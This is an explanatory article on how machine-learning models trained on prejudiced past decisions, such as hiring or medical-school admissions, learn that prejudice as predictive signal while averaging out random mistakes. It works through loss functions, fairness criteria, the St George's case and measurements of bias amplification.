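# Why machine-learning models learn discrimination in their training data as signal, and what can be done about it

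## What do bias, noise and signal mean for a trained model?

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. In its most common form, supervised learning, people collect past cases with their answers, and an algorithm searches for a formula that predicts each case's answer from its facts. People can then apply this formula, called the model, to cases that have no answer yet. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. In both settings, the recorded answers are often past decisions by people who may have treated some groups unjustly.

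A medical school in the United Kingdom ran into this problem in the 1980s. It received far more applications than it had places, so it developed a program to help sort them, using admission files from earlier years as examples. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) reports in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. Lowry and Macpherson wrote in a British medical journal in 1988 that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

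### A hiring example

A hypothetical company has files on 2,000 past job applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 500 applicants were qualified. The company's managers hired 450 of the qualified applicants from group A (90%) and 200 from group B (40%), and they never hired an unqualified applicant. The company now trains a model on these files to screen new applicants.

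The inputs are whatever the model receives about an applicant, such as test scores, schooling, past jobs and perhaps the applicant's group. The recorded label is the outcome in the training data that the model learns to predict. Here it is the managers' decision, "hired" or "not hired", coded as 1 or 0. The true outcome is whether the applicant is qualified, which the company would rather know. Nobody recorded it, but we assume for simplicity that the files contain enough information to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

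*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes two functions of the inputs, a true one that the user wants and a biased one that generated the data. It points out that the true function is difficult to recover from the biased one without some assumption about how they relate. The true outcome can also be hard to record. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that "success" in a job is ambiguous, and that employers typically observe it only for the people they hired. Employers therefore use past decisions as a stand-in.

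Group membership in the example is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. Even if the company deleted it from the files, proxies could remain. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about the protected attribute. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives area code and hairstyle as possible proxies for race.

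Training also needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction lies from the recorded label. Under squared loss, a common choice, a prediction of 0.9 for an applicant whom the managers hired costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the same prediction for an applicant whom they turned away costs 0.81. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, define the empirical risk of a model *f* as its average loss over the *n* cases on file:

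$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *x* is an applicant's inputs and *y* is the recorded label. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a family of candidate models, the one that makes this average smallest. We can reasonably hope that a low average on old files will carry over to new applicants if they come from the same population and there are enough files.

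The loss formula includes *y*, which records whether an applicant was hired, but has no term for whether the applicant was qualified. A high score for one of the 300 qualified B applicants whom the managers rejected therefore adds as much to the loss as the same score for a rejected applicant who could not do the job.

### The word "bias"

People use "bias" for several unrelated things, which are easy to confuse. The teaching column *Word of the Week* lists five meanings in use among people who work with data, and three of them matter most here.

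In statistics, bias is systematic error, the difference between the average result of an estimation method and the true value. It can arise without anyone behaving badly, as when a bathroom scale always reads a kilogram too high. The company's hiring record is also biased in this sense if an analyst uses the share of applicants hired to estimate the share qualified. The record gives 45% for group A and 20% for group B, but the true share is 50% for both, so the estimate is 5 percentage points too low for A and 30 too low for B.

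In everyday speech and in most writing about AI and ethics, bias means unjust treatment of a group. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as stereotyping, prejudice or favouritism towards some people or things over others. A screening model is meant to tell applicants apart, which is not in itself unjust. Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore uses "differentiation" for neutral distinctions and reserves "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal ones. The managers are differentiating when they prefer a qualified applicant to an unqualified one, but it is discrimination if they give one qualified applicant a 90% chance and another a 40% chance because of their groups.

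Engineers also use "bias" to mean the constant term in a model, which has nothing to do with prejudice. Many models have the form *y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*, where *b* is the bias. Google gives the example of an amusement park that charges 2 euros to enter and half a euro for each hour inside, so *b* is 2.

"Bias" also appears in the term "inductive bias", which Hellström and colleagues trace to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. Mitchell meant a preference for some formulas over others, such as straight lines over wiggly curves. Learning requires such a preference because infinitely many formulas fit any set of data perfectly, most of them by memorising it. The term "biased data" has two conflicting meanings. Some people use it for data that do not represent the population, and others for data in which the groups are of unequal size. If group B made up a tenth of all applicants, a representative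 sample would be unbiased in the first sense and biased in the second.

Systematic error can occur without unjust treatment. Suppose a second set of managers is careless instead of prejudiced. They too never hire an unqualified applicant, but they wrongly reject 35% of the qualified applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
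| Qualified | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Prejudiced managers: hired | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Prejudiced managers: qualified but rejected | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Careless managers: hired | 325 | 325 | 650 |
| Careless managers: qualified but rejected | 175 | 175 | 350 |

Both records contain 650 hires and 350 wrong rejections, and they differ only in which applicants were wrongly rejected. The careless record is also biased as an estimate of how many applicants are qualified, since it gives 32.5% for each group when the true figure is 50%, but it does not favour either group.

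### Signal and noise

Signal is any regularity in the inputs that improves prediction of the recorded label. Noise is the part of the label that the inputs cannot predict. Hardt and Recht give the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a marine snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule is to predict "male" for eight rings or fewer and "female" for nine or more. This rule beats guessing, so the rings carry some signal, but it still makes many mistakes, and no other rule based on the ring count alone would remove them.

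The split can be exact. Write *r(x)* for the chance that an applicant with inputs *x* got hired, and *p(x)* for the model's prediction of that chance. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), a statistical paper on comparing prediction rules, derives the following for squared loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = E[r(1-r)] + E[(p-r)^2]$$

The first term is the noise, the random variation among people with the same inputs, and it stays the same whichever model the company picks. The second term is the squared distance between the model's predictions and the real hiring chances, and training can shrink it. Among the 500 qualified B applicants in the prejudiced record, *r* is 0.4, so the noise is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. About 200 of them got the job, and nothing in the files distinguishes them from the rest.

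Noise in this sense depends on what the files contain. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) points out that this irreducible error depends only on the task, but that the choice of inputs is part of the task. Suppose one of the careless managers was far stricter than the others. If the files don't record who read each application, that manager's rejections look random. If they do, a model can use the reader's name to predict some of those rejections, and part of the noise becomes signal.

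A pattern can be signal without being morally justified. In the prejudiced record, a qualified applicant's chance of being hired is 90% in one group and 40% in the other, compared with an average of 65%. Group membership therefore helps predict who is hired, and a model trained on the record learns the prejudice. In the careless record, the chance is 65% in both groups, so group membership predicts nothing and training averages out the carelessness.

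### Four faults in a record

The prejudiced record has label bias, meaning systematic differences between the recorded label and the true outcome that disfavour one group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measure it by the share of truly positive cases in the disadvantaged group that the record marks as negative. That share is 0.6 for group B and 0.1 for group A. If the wrongful rejections in group A were ordinary slips, the record contains some carelessness as well as prejudice. Real records probably contain both. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, model a loan officer's decisions this way, with one probability for a bias that affects only applicants from poor neighbourhoods and another for random mistakes that can affect anybody.

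The careless record has label noise, meaning random differences between the recorded label and the true outcome that do not depend on group. These errors can still be more common for one true label than another. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting label errors, distinguishes noise that affects all cases equally from noise whose rate depends on the true label. The careless managers produce label-dependent noise, since they make mistakes only about qualified people. Papers use these terms differently. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) counts errors linked to discrimination as another type of label noise, while *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that noise that differs between demographic groups is commonly called label bias, "somewhat confusingly". Whatever the errors are called, the important question is whether they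 depend on group.

Under-representation is a shortage of examples from one group, and it can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose a company's managers judged every applicant correctly, but its files cover 1,000 applicants from group A and only 50 from group B. If qualified B applicants tend to come from different schools or describe their work differently, 50 files may be too few for a model to learn that. Ceccon and colleagues reproduce under-representation in experiments by deleting part of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and label bias separately by flipping labels. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the data contains few successful people from group B.

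The last fault is selective labels, where the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Suppose the company tries to improve its model by replacing the label "hired" with each person's performance rating after a year in the job. The 650 people hired have ratings, but the other 1,350 applicants do not. The applicants without ratings include the 300 qualified B applicants whom the managers rejected and every unqualified applicant, so the model has hardly any failures to learn from. Real datasets have the same gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a bank does not observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, had demographic data on all applicants to a firm but measures of quality only for those who got an interview.

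Selective labels can turn into label bias when unobserved outcomes are recorded as zeros. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as *Y = ZY\**, where *Y\** is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 for people whom the decision-maker selected and 0 for the rest. Everyone the managers turned away therefore gets a zero, regardless of their true outcome. An analyst who knows this can treat those zeros as missing data, but reading them as failures recreates the prejudiced record, with 300 qualified people from group B marked as unfit.

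### Three criteria of equal treatment

To say whether a model treats groups equally, researchers compare its acceptance rates. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose label is positive. Equalised odds also requires it among people whose label is negative. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the last two in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected that demographic parity allows an employer to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match.

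The careless managers meet all three criteria. They hire 32.5% of each group, made up of 65% of the qualified people and none of the unqualified. The prejudiced managers hire 45% of one group and 20% of the other, which fails demographic parity. They hire 90% of the qualified people in one group and 40% in the other, which fails equal opportunity and therefore equalised odds.

Those verdicts depend on using "qualified" as the label. Hardt and colleagues likewise define their criteria in terms of a true outcome and assume that the training data contain it. The company's files contain only "hired". If that is the label, a model that copied every decision of the prejudiced managers would satisfy equalised odds perfectly, because it would accept everyone they hired, in both groups, and nobody else.

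## Why does training keep a prejudice and average out random mistakes?

Nothing in the company's files distinguishes the 200 qualified B applicants the prejudiced managers hired from the 300 they rejected, so a model cannot reproduce those 500 decisions individually. It can only reproduce how often the managers hired qualified B applicants, and training pushes it towards that rate whatever the reason for it.

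### The best prediction is an average

Managers hired some proportion, *r*, of the applicants who share a given set of inputs. The model must give all these applicants the same prediction, *p*. Their average squared loss is *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*², which equals *r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)². The first term is the noise, and only the second depends on *p*, so the loss is lowest when *p* = *r*. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the resulting model as "a statistical lookup table", which gives the frequency of positive labels for each combination of inputs.

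Engineers more often train this kind of model with log loss, also known as cross-entropy. It charges −log₂ *p* for a hired applicant and −log₂(1 − *p*) for a rejected one. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits if the managers hired the applicant and 3.32 bits if they didn't, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average cost is

$$L(p) = -r\log_2 p - (1-r)\log_2(1-p)$$

and its slope, apart from a constant factor, is

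$$\frac{p-r}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when *p* is below *r* and positive when *p* is above it, so the loss is again lowest at *p* = *r*. The loss there is the entropy of the label, *H(r)*, which measures uncertainty and equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an outcome that is certain.

These results describe the best possible model. A real model is chosen from a limited family of formulas and trained on a limited number of files, so it only approximates the averages.

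The training data records every rejection as a zero, whether the manager was tired or prejudiced. The model that best fits the data therefore predicts the managers' own hiring rates, including the effect of their prejudice.

### What group membership is worth to the model

Suppose the company first trains a model on files that neither state nor reveal an applicant's group. Each set of managers hired 650 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, so the best prediction for a qualified applicant is a 0.65 chance of being hired, whichever record the model is trained on. The company then adds a column for group and trains again.

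| Qualified applicants only | Careless record | Prejudiced record |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction without group | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Best prediction for A, with group | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Best prediction for B, with group | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Lowest log loss without group | 0.934 bits | 0.934 bits |
| Lowest log loss with group | 0.934 bits | 0.720 bits |
| Lowest squared loss without group | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
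| Lowest squared loss with group | 0.2275 | 0.1650 |

The 0.720 bits is the average of 0.469 bits for qualified applicants in group A, whom the managers nearly always hired, and 0.971 bits for those in group B, whose chances were close to even. Unqualified applicants add nothing to the saving, because the managers always rejected them and the model can predict that with certainty. The saving averaged over all 2,000 applicants is therefore half of 0.214, or 0.107 bits.

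Information theory has a name for this saving. Write *Y* for the recorded label, *A* for group and *X* for the other inputs. The lowest log loss that any model can reach without group is the average entropy of *Y* given *X*, and with group it is the average entropy given both. The difference is the conditional mutual information between label and group:

$$I(Y;A \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, A)$$

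*Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves this equality for any added input. The equality limits how much a model that already makes the best use of *X* can gain from learning each applicant's group.

The exact reduction depends on the loss function. Squared loss falls by 0.0625 among the qualified, the square of the 0.25 difference between each group's rate and 0.65. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for labels with more than two possible values, log loss is the only loss whose reduction meets a basic requirement for a measure of information, which is that processing an input can never make it more useful. With a yes-or-no label, other measures also meet this requirement.

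*MinShap* (2026), a paper on finding redundant inputs, proves that for every loss whose only minimum is the true probability, extra inputs fail to lower the loss only if the label is independent of them given the other inputs. In hiring, an applicant's group is therefore useless to the model only if the managers' decisions did not vary with group among applicants whose files were otherwise the same. This is also true when the other inputs already reveal the applicant's group, but then the model can get the same information from those inputs.

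### One step of training

Most training starts with a poor model and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss. Logistic regression, which Stanford's *Logistic Regression* lecture slides call the foundation of neural networks, is simple enough to follow by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score to a probability with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

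To see how the loss responds to one weight, take a single applicant with label *y*. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss with respect to *p* is (*p* − *y*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), by the formula above. The slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels the denominator. Raising the weight on input *x* by one unit raises *z* by *x*. The slope with respect to the weight is therefore (*p* − *y*)*x*, and training moves the weight the opposite way:

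$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \cdot \text{average of } (y-p)\,x$$

Here *η* is the step size and *y* − *p* is the model's error on that applicant. A weight changes only if the errors correlate with its input.

We code group A as +1 and group B as −1, and start from a model that gives every qualified applicant a 0.65 chance of being hired and puts no weight on group. The error is +0.35 for a qualified applicant who was hired and −0.65 for one who was rejected. Unqualified applicants have errors close to zero, so we can leave them out.

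In the careless record, 325 of each group's qualified applicants were hired and 175 were rejected. The errors total 325 × 0.35 = 113.75 for those hired and 175 × (−0.65) = −113.75 for those rejected. These cancel, so the weight on group stays at zero however many training steps the company runs.

In the prejudiced record, however, the errors in group A add up to 450 × 0.35 − 50 × 0.65 = +125, and those in group B to 200 × 0.35 − 300 × 0.65 = −125. Multiplying by the group codes turns both into +125, so the average over the 1,000 qualified applicants is 0.25. After one step of size 1, the weight on group is 0.25, and the predictions move from 0.65 to about 0.70 for A and 0.59 for B. Further steps widen the gap until the errors cancel within each group, when the predictions are 0.90 for A and 0.40 for B.

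Random mistakes would not cancel so exactly in real files. With 500 qualified applicants per group, chance alone typically separates the two hiring rates by about 3 percentage points, compared with 50 points for prejudice.

Human mistakes are usually less random than those of the careless managers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a paper on human labelling, observes that much of the machine-learning literature treats labelling errors as purely random, although some cases are harder to judge and some annotators are consistently less reliable. Such a pattern changes the weight on group only if it correlates with group. If one strict manager reads applications from both groups in equal shares, the strictness can change the weight on the manager's name but not the weight on group.

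Even when random mistakes average out, they shrink the visible difference between qualified and unqualified people. A perfect record would give a qualified applicant a score of 1, while the careless record gives 0.65, which reduces the difference by a third. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same shrinkage in a simulated drug trial, where three annotators labelled adverse events and a logistic regression then estimated the drug's effect. Random errors pulled the estimate towards zero, to 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall but undercounted adverse events in only one arm of the trial. Their labels produced estimates of 0.37 when the undercount was in the treatment group and 1.43 when it was in the control group. Similarly, a company that checked only what share of its old decisions were right could not tell the careless managers from the prejudiced ones, since both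 sets of managers in the example got 350 decisions wrong.

### The model has no concept of discrimination

The group variable is a column of numbers in these calculations. If someone swapped the headings "group" and "owns a bicycle", training would produce the same weights and predictions. A manager's dislike of group B and respect for a good test score both appear in the data as correlations with the label, and the update rule applies the same calculation to both. To make training treat them differently, someone would have to change the objective, the inputs or the labels.

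Ordinary training does favour one kind of equal treatment, calibration by group. A model is calibrated by group if its scores match the rate of positive labels within each group, so that 40% of the B applicants who score 0.4 have a positive label, and likewise for A. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that under squared loss, the average departure from calibration is at most four times the square root of the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of the best model that uses group. Training that removes the excess loss therefore also removes the miscalibration. In the hiring example, the model that gives every qualified applicant 0.65 has an excess loss of 0.0625 among the qualified and is miscalibrated by 0.25, exactly the square root.

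Liu and her co-authors also prove that when groups have different rates of positive labels, the scores move further from two other standards as the excess loss shrinks. One standard requires equal average scores across groups, and the other requires equal average scores across groups among people with the same label. They tested ordinary training on a standard income dataset and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the scores were close to calibrated even when the model did not receive the group attribute.

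Calibration here means agreement with the recorded label. A company that audited the model trained on the prejudiced record would find that 40% of the B applicants with a score of 0.4 had got the job. The model would pass the audit even though all the B applicants with that score were qualified.

### Two worlds with the same record

We cannot tell from the record whether the managers knew something that would justify the model's lower scores for group B.

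Suppose 500 applicants in each group have a "strong" file, meaning one with the test scores and experience that the company looks for. In a "prejudice world", all of them can do the job, but the managers turn down most of those from group B because of their group. In a "skills-gap world", only 450 of the A applicants with strong files can do the job, and only 200 of the B applicants, perhaps because their schools prepared them less well. The managers interview everyone with a strong file and hire exactly those who can do the work, but they never write down what they learned in the interviews.

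| | Prejudice world: A | Prejudice world: B | Skills-gap world: A | Skills-gap world: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Able to do the job | 500 | 500 | 450 | 200 |
| Hired | 450 | 200 | 450 | 200 |
| Able but rejected | 50 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The files show only each group's rates of strong files and hires, which are the same in both worlds. A given model therefore has the same loss in both, and the same training procedure returns the same model. That model gives a B applicant with a strong file a score of 0.40, which is an accurate estimate of the applicant's chance of being able to do the job in the skills-gap world, but in the prejudice world that chance is 1. More files of the same kind would not help, because both worlds produce them at the same rates.

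The original hiring example includes the assumption that the files are enough to tell who is qualified, which rules out the skills-gap world. Any such assumption has to come from outside the data.

Hardt and colleagues constructed a mathematical version of this problem in the paper that introduced equalised odds. In one scenario, the useful evidence is something like a driving record, and the best score adds a bonus or penalty for group, which looks like profiling. In the other, the best score uses only something like income, which predicts repayment directly but differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the label, the group and the scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. The label is correct in both, but we can't tell from that distribution why group predicts it, whereas in the hiring worlds we can't tell from the data whether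 the label is correct at all.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) concludes that no criterion that depends only on the observed data can distinguish the two scenarios. This applies to both fairness tests and loss functions. *Classification* similarly notes that unequal acceptance rates may come from a spiteful decision-maker or from an inequality elsewhere in society, and it treats both as cause for concern.

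Researchers who want to correct a biased record have to add the missing assumption themselves. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a model of labelling bias in which a fixed share of group B's positive labels turn negative, much as in the prejudiced record. They assume that truly positive cases are equally common in both groups, which rules out a skills gap. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but defend it where outside evidence supports it, as with crimes that occur at similar rates across groups but lead to very different arrest rates.

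### A model of the judge

Psychologists studied models trained on human decisions long before machine learning became common in hiring. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) traces the practice to a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the harvest. A formula fitted to their ratings matched the experts closely but had little correlation with the actual yield. The formula showed that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

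The best-known early test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). It used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic based on a personality test with 11 scales. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scale scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses.

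Eighty-six percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Even when formulas were built on a tenth of the patients and tested on the rest, they beat their psychologists 72% of the time. But the improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula's predictions.

Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead a clinician to rate the same profile differently on different days, and a formula fitted to many ratings averages those fluctuations away. He expressed it with an equation from earlier research on judgement:

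$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

*R_e* is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and *R_s* is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's answers. *G* is how closely these two formulas agree, and *C* measures any skill that a linear formula misses. For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68 and *R_e* was 0.46, and their product is the model's 0.31. Multiplying by an *R_s* of 0.77 reduces this to 0.24, and the skill that the linear formula misses raises it only to about 0.28.

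The formula removes the penalty from *R_s*, but *G* is the same for the model as for the judge. If a psychologist consistently gives too much weight to an uninformative scale, both the psychologist and the model have a low *G*. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who had already written in a 1965 book that if judges share misconceptions about what some piece of information is worth, a simulation of them will misuse it too.

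Another of Goldberg's results supports this explanation. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging across people had already removed most of the random variation, so there was little left for the formula to remove.

Armstrong's review found that models of experts forecast more accurately than the experts in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurately in one, and equally well in two. He warned that consistency can do harm when experts rely on bad cues. He noted that journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so a researcher with such a finding is better off with unreliable reviewers. Similarly, a qualified B applicant might get past a prejudiced manager on a day when the manager is inattentive.

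Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. It did so by favouring the moves it rated most probable, which works like a vote among the players. This requires the players' errors to be uncorrelated (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025), because a mistake that most of them share wins the vote.

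### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a medical school in London, tried to automate its admissions in the 1980s with hopes much like Goldberg's. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who also assessed applications, wrote the program to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer. Most of the selection therefore happened on paper.

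He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote rules to imitate them. By 1979, he had modified the program so that its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A blot on the profession*, an editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database). By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost 3 points on average. Some staff noticed these rules in an internal review. Franglen told them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

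In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the commission's report was dated 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures. The commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

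Franglen wrote the rules and adjusted them by hand; no algorithm chose the 15 points by minimising a loss. Later accounts often present the case as machine learning anyway. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, says that the hospital "trained an algorithm" to replicate its staff's evaluations. Franglen did, however, follow the procedure that training automates. He compared the output with past decisions and changed the weights until the two agreed. The case is therefore good evidence that matching a biased panel's decisions is enough to reproduce its bias, whether a person or an algorithm does the matching. It is weaker evidence about how much of the bias carries over, because a 90–95% correlation across all applicants leaves room for the program to have been somewhat harsher or milder than the panel towards any one group.

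St George's was not unusually hostile to minority applicants. Lowry and Macpherson point out that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and they worried about schools that had no program to inspect. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* later followed 6,901 people who applied to the United Kingdom's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other factors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to get a place. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names on the forms. Surnames would therefore have helped a model trained on those decisions to predict them.

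## When does a model copy, enlarge or reverse the bias in its data?

A model trained on the prejudiced record copies the managers' hiring rates, scoring qualified applicants 0.90 if they are from group A and 0.40 if they are from group B. When the company turns these scores into decisions, it can enlarge the prejudice or hide it. If the company instead trains the model on a different label, such as how well the people it hired performed, prejudice in the old decisions can end up helping the group it was aimed at.

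### From scores to decisions

Suppose the company accepts everyone who scores at least 0.5. The model then accepts all 500 qualified A applicants and rejects all B applicants, whereas the managers rejected 60% of the qualified B applicants. The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates among qualified applicants doubles from 50 percentage points to 100.

This is the best the model can do by the usual standard of accuracy. It disagrees with the record on 250 of the 2,000 applicants, made up of the 50 qualified A applicants whom the managers rejected and the 200 B applicants whom they hired. The company could instead reproduce the managers' hiring rates by accepting a random 90% of qualified A applicants and a random 40% of qualified B applicants. But it would often pick different people than the managers did, so it would disagree with the record on about 330 applicants.

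Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how much the most accurate possible classifier over-predicts the more common label when the inputs follow bell curves. If three-quarters of cases are positive and the inputs barely separate positives from negatives, it predicts "positive" for almost every case, and any correction makes it less accurate. They found the same pattern in a real dataset on drug consumption, where 78% of cases had the more common label and a simple classifier predicted that label 12 percentage points too often.

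A small change in the managers' behaviour would reverse the effect of the cutoff. If they had hired 55% of the qualified B applicants, the model would score those applicants at 0.55 and accept them all. It would then accept every qualified applicant and nobody else, despite learning from a prejudiced record. The scores would still reflect the prejudice, which would matter again if the company had a fixed number of places and filled them in order of score.

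| | Managers hired | Cutoff of 0.5 accepts | Ranking, same number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers hire 40% of qualified B | 450 A, 200 B | 500 A, 0 B | 500 A, 150 B |
| Managers hire 55% of qualified B | 450 A, 275 B | 500 A, 500 B | 500 A, 225 B |

The ranking puts every qualified A applicant ahead of every B applicant, so group B gets only the places left over. In both rows, that is 50 fewer than the managers gave it.

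*Mind the Gap* (2024) separates the disparity in the scores from the disparity that the cutoff adds. It defines a person's "margin complement" as the decision, coded 1 or 0, minus the score. In the original example, the margin complement is +0.10 for qualified A applicants and −0.40 for qualified B applicants, so the cutoff adds 0.50 to the score gap of 0.50. In the 55% version, it is +0.10 and +0.45, so the cutoff cancels the score gap of 0.35.

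### Measurements of bias amplification

Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's predictions differ more between groups than its training data do. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, measures it as the gap in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labelled data. By that measure, the 0.5 cutoff in the original hiring example amplifies the gap among qualified applicants by 50 percentage points.

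The best-known early measurement of a model enlarging bias comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model to identify activities in photographs and the people doing them. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training data, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. On average, the predictions leaned 5 percentage points further towards the gender that the training data already favoured, and for the most lopsided activities they leaned 7 points further.

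Much of this kind of amplification can come from the cutoff. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-analysed predictions from the 2017 study's second task, identifying objects in photographs. The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, but the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff so that the model predicted "man" at the right rate, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for keeping gender ratios close to those in the training data had only reduced it to 0.021.

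Wang and Russakovsky also found that the 2017 measure mixed up errors in recognising objects with errors in recognising gender. Men appeared in 70% of the images with keyboards, but in 83% of the model's predictions of keyboards. The share rose because the model too often labelled a person near a keyboard as a man, even though it predicted too few keyboards in images of men. A hiring model that receives each applicant's group as an input can't make the second kind of error.

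Giving only the top answer explains just part of the increase in bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) tested whether a model's gender ratios stayed within set limits of those in the training data. The ratios fell outside the limits in 173 cases when the model gave only its top answer for each image, and in 109 cases when they were calculated from its probabilities. A perfectly trained model would stay within the limits on the second test, because its probabilities would match the rates in the data.

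Real models fall short of that ideal for several reasons. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent, the step-by-step training method, gives too much weight to weakly predictive inputs when training data are scarce. If most of those inputs point towards one label, the model over-predicts it. Removing the inputs responsible eliminated 95% of the excess in one image model without reducing its accuracy. In the controlled experiments reported in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022), amplification varied with a model's accuracy, size and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than what the model was supposed to predict. This is worrying for hiring, where a first name often reveals an applicant's sex more clearly than a CV reveals ability.

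*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training can produce a model that fits the majority and neglects features specific to the minority. It also derives a lower limit on the extra training needed to get past that stage. Design choices can strongly affect bias in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that a basic model generated men and women in nearly the same proportions as its training images, while deeper versions exaggerated the majority. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), changing the number of generation steps, without retraining, was enough to switch a model from reducing bias to amplifying it.

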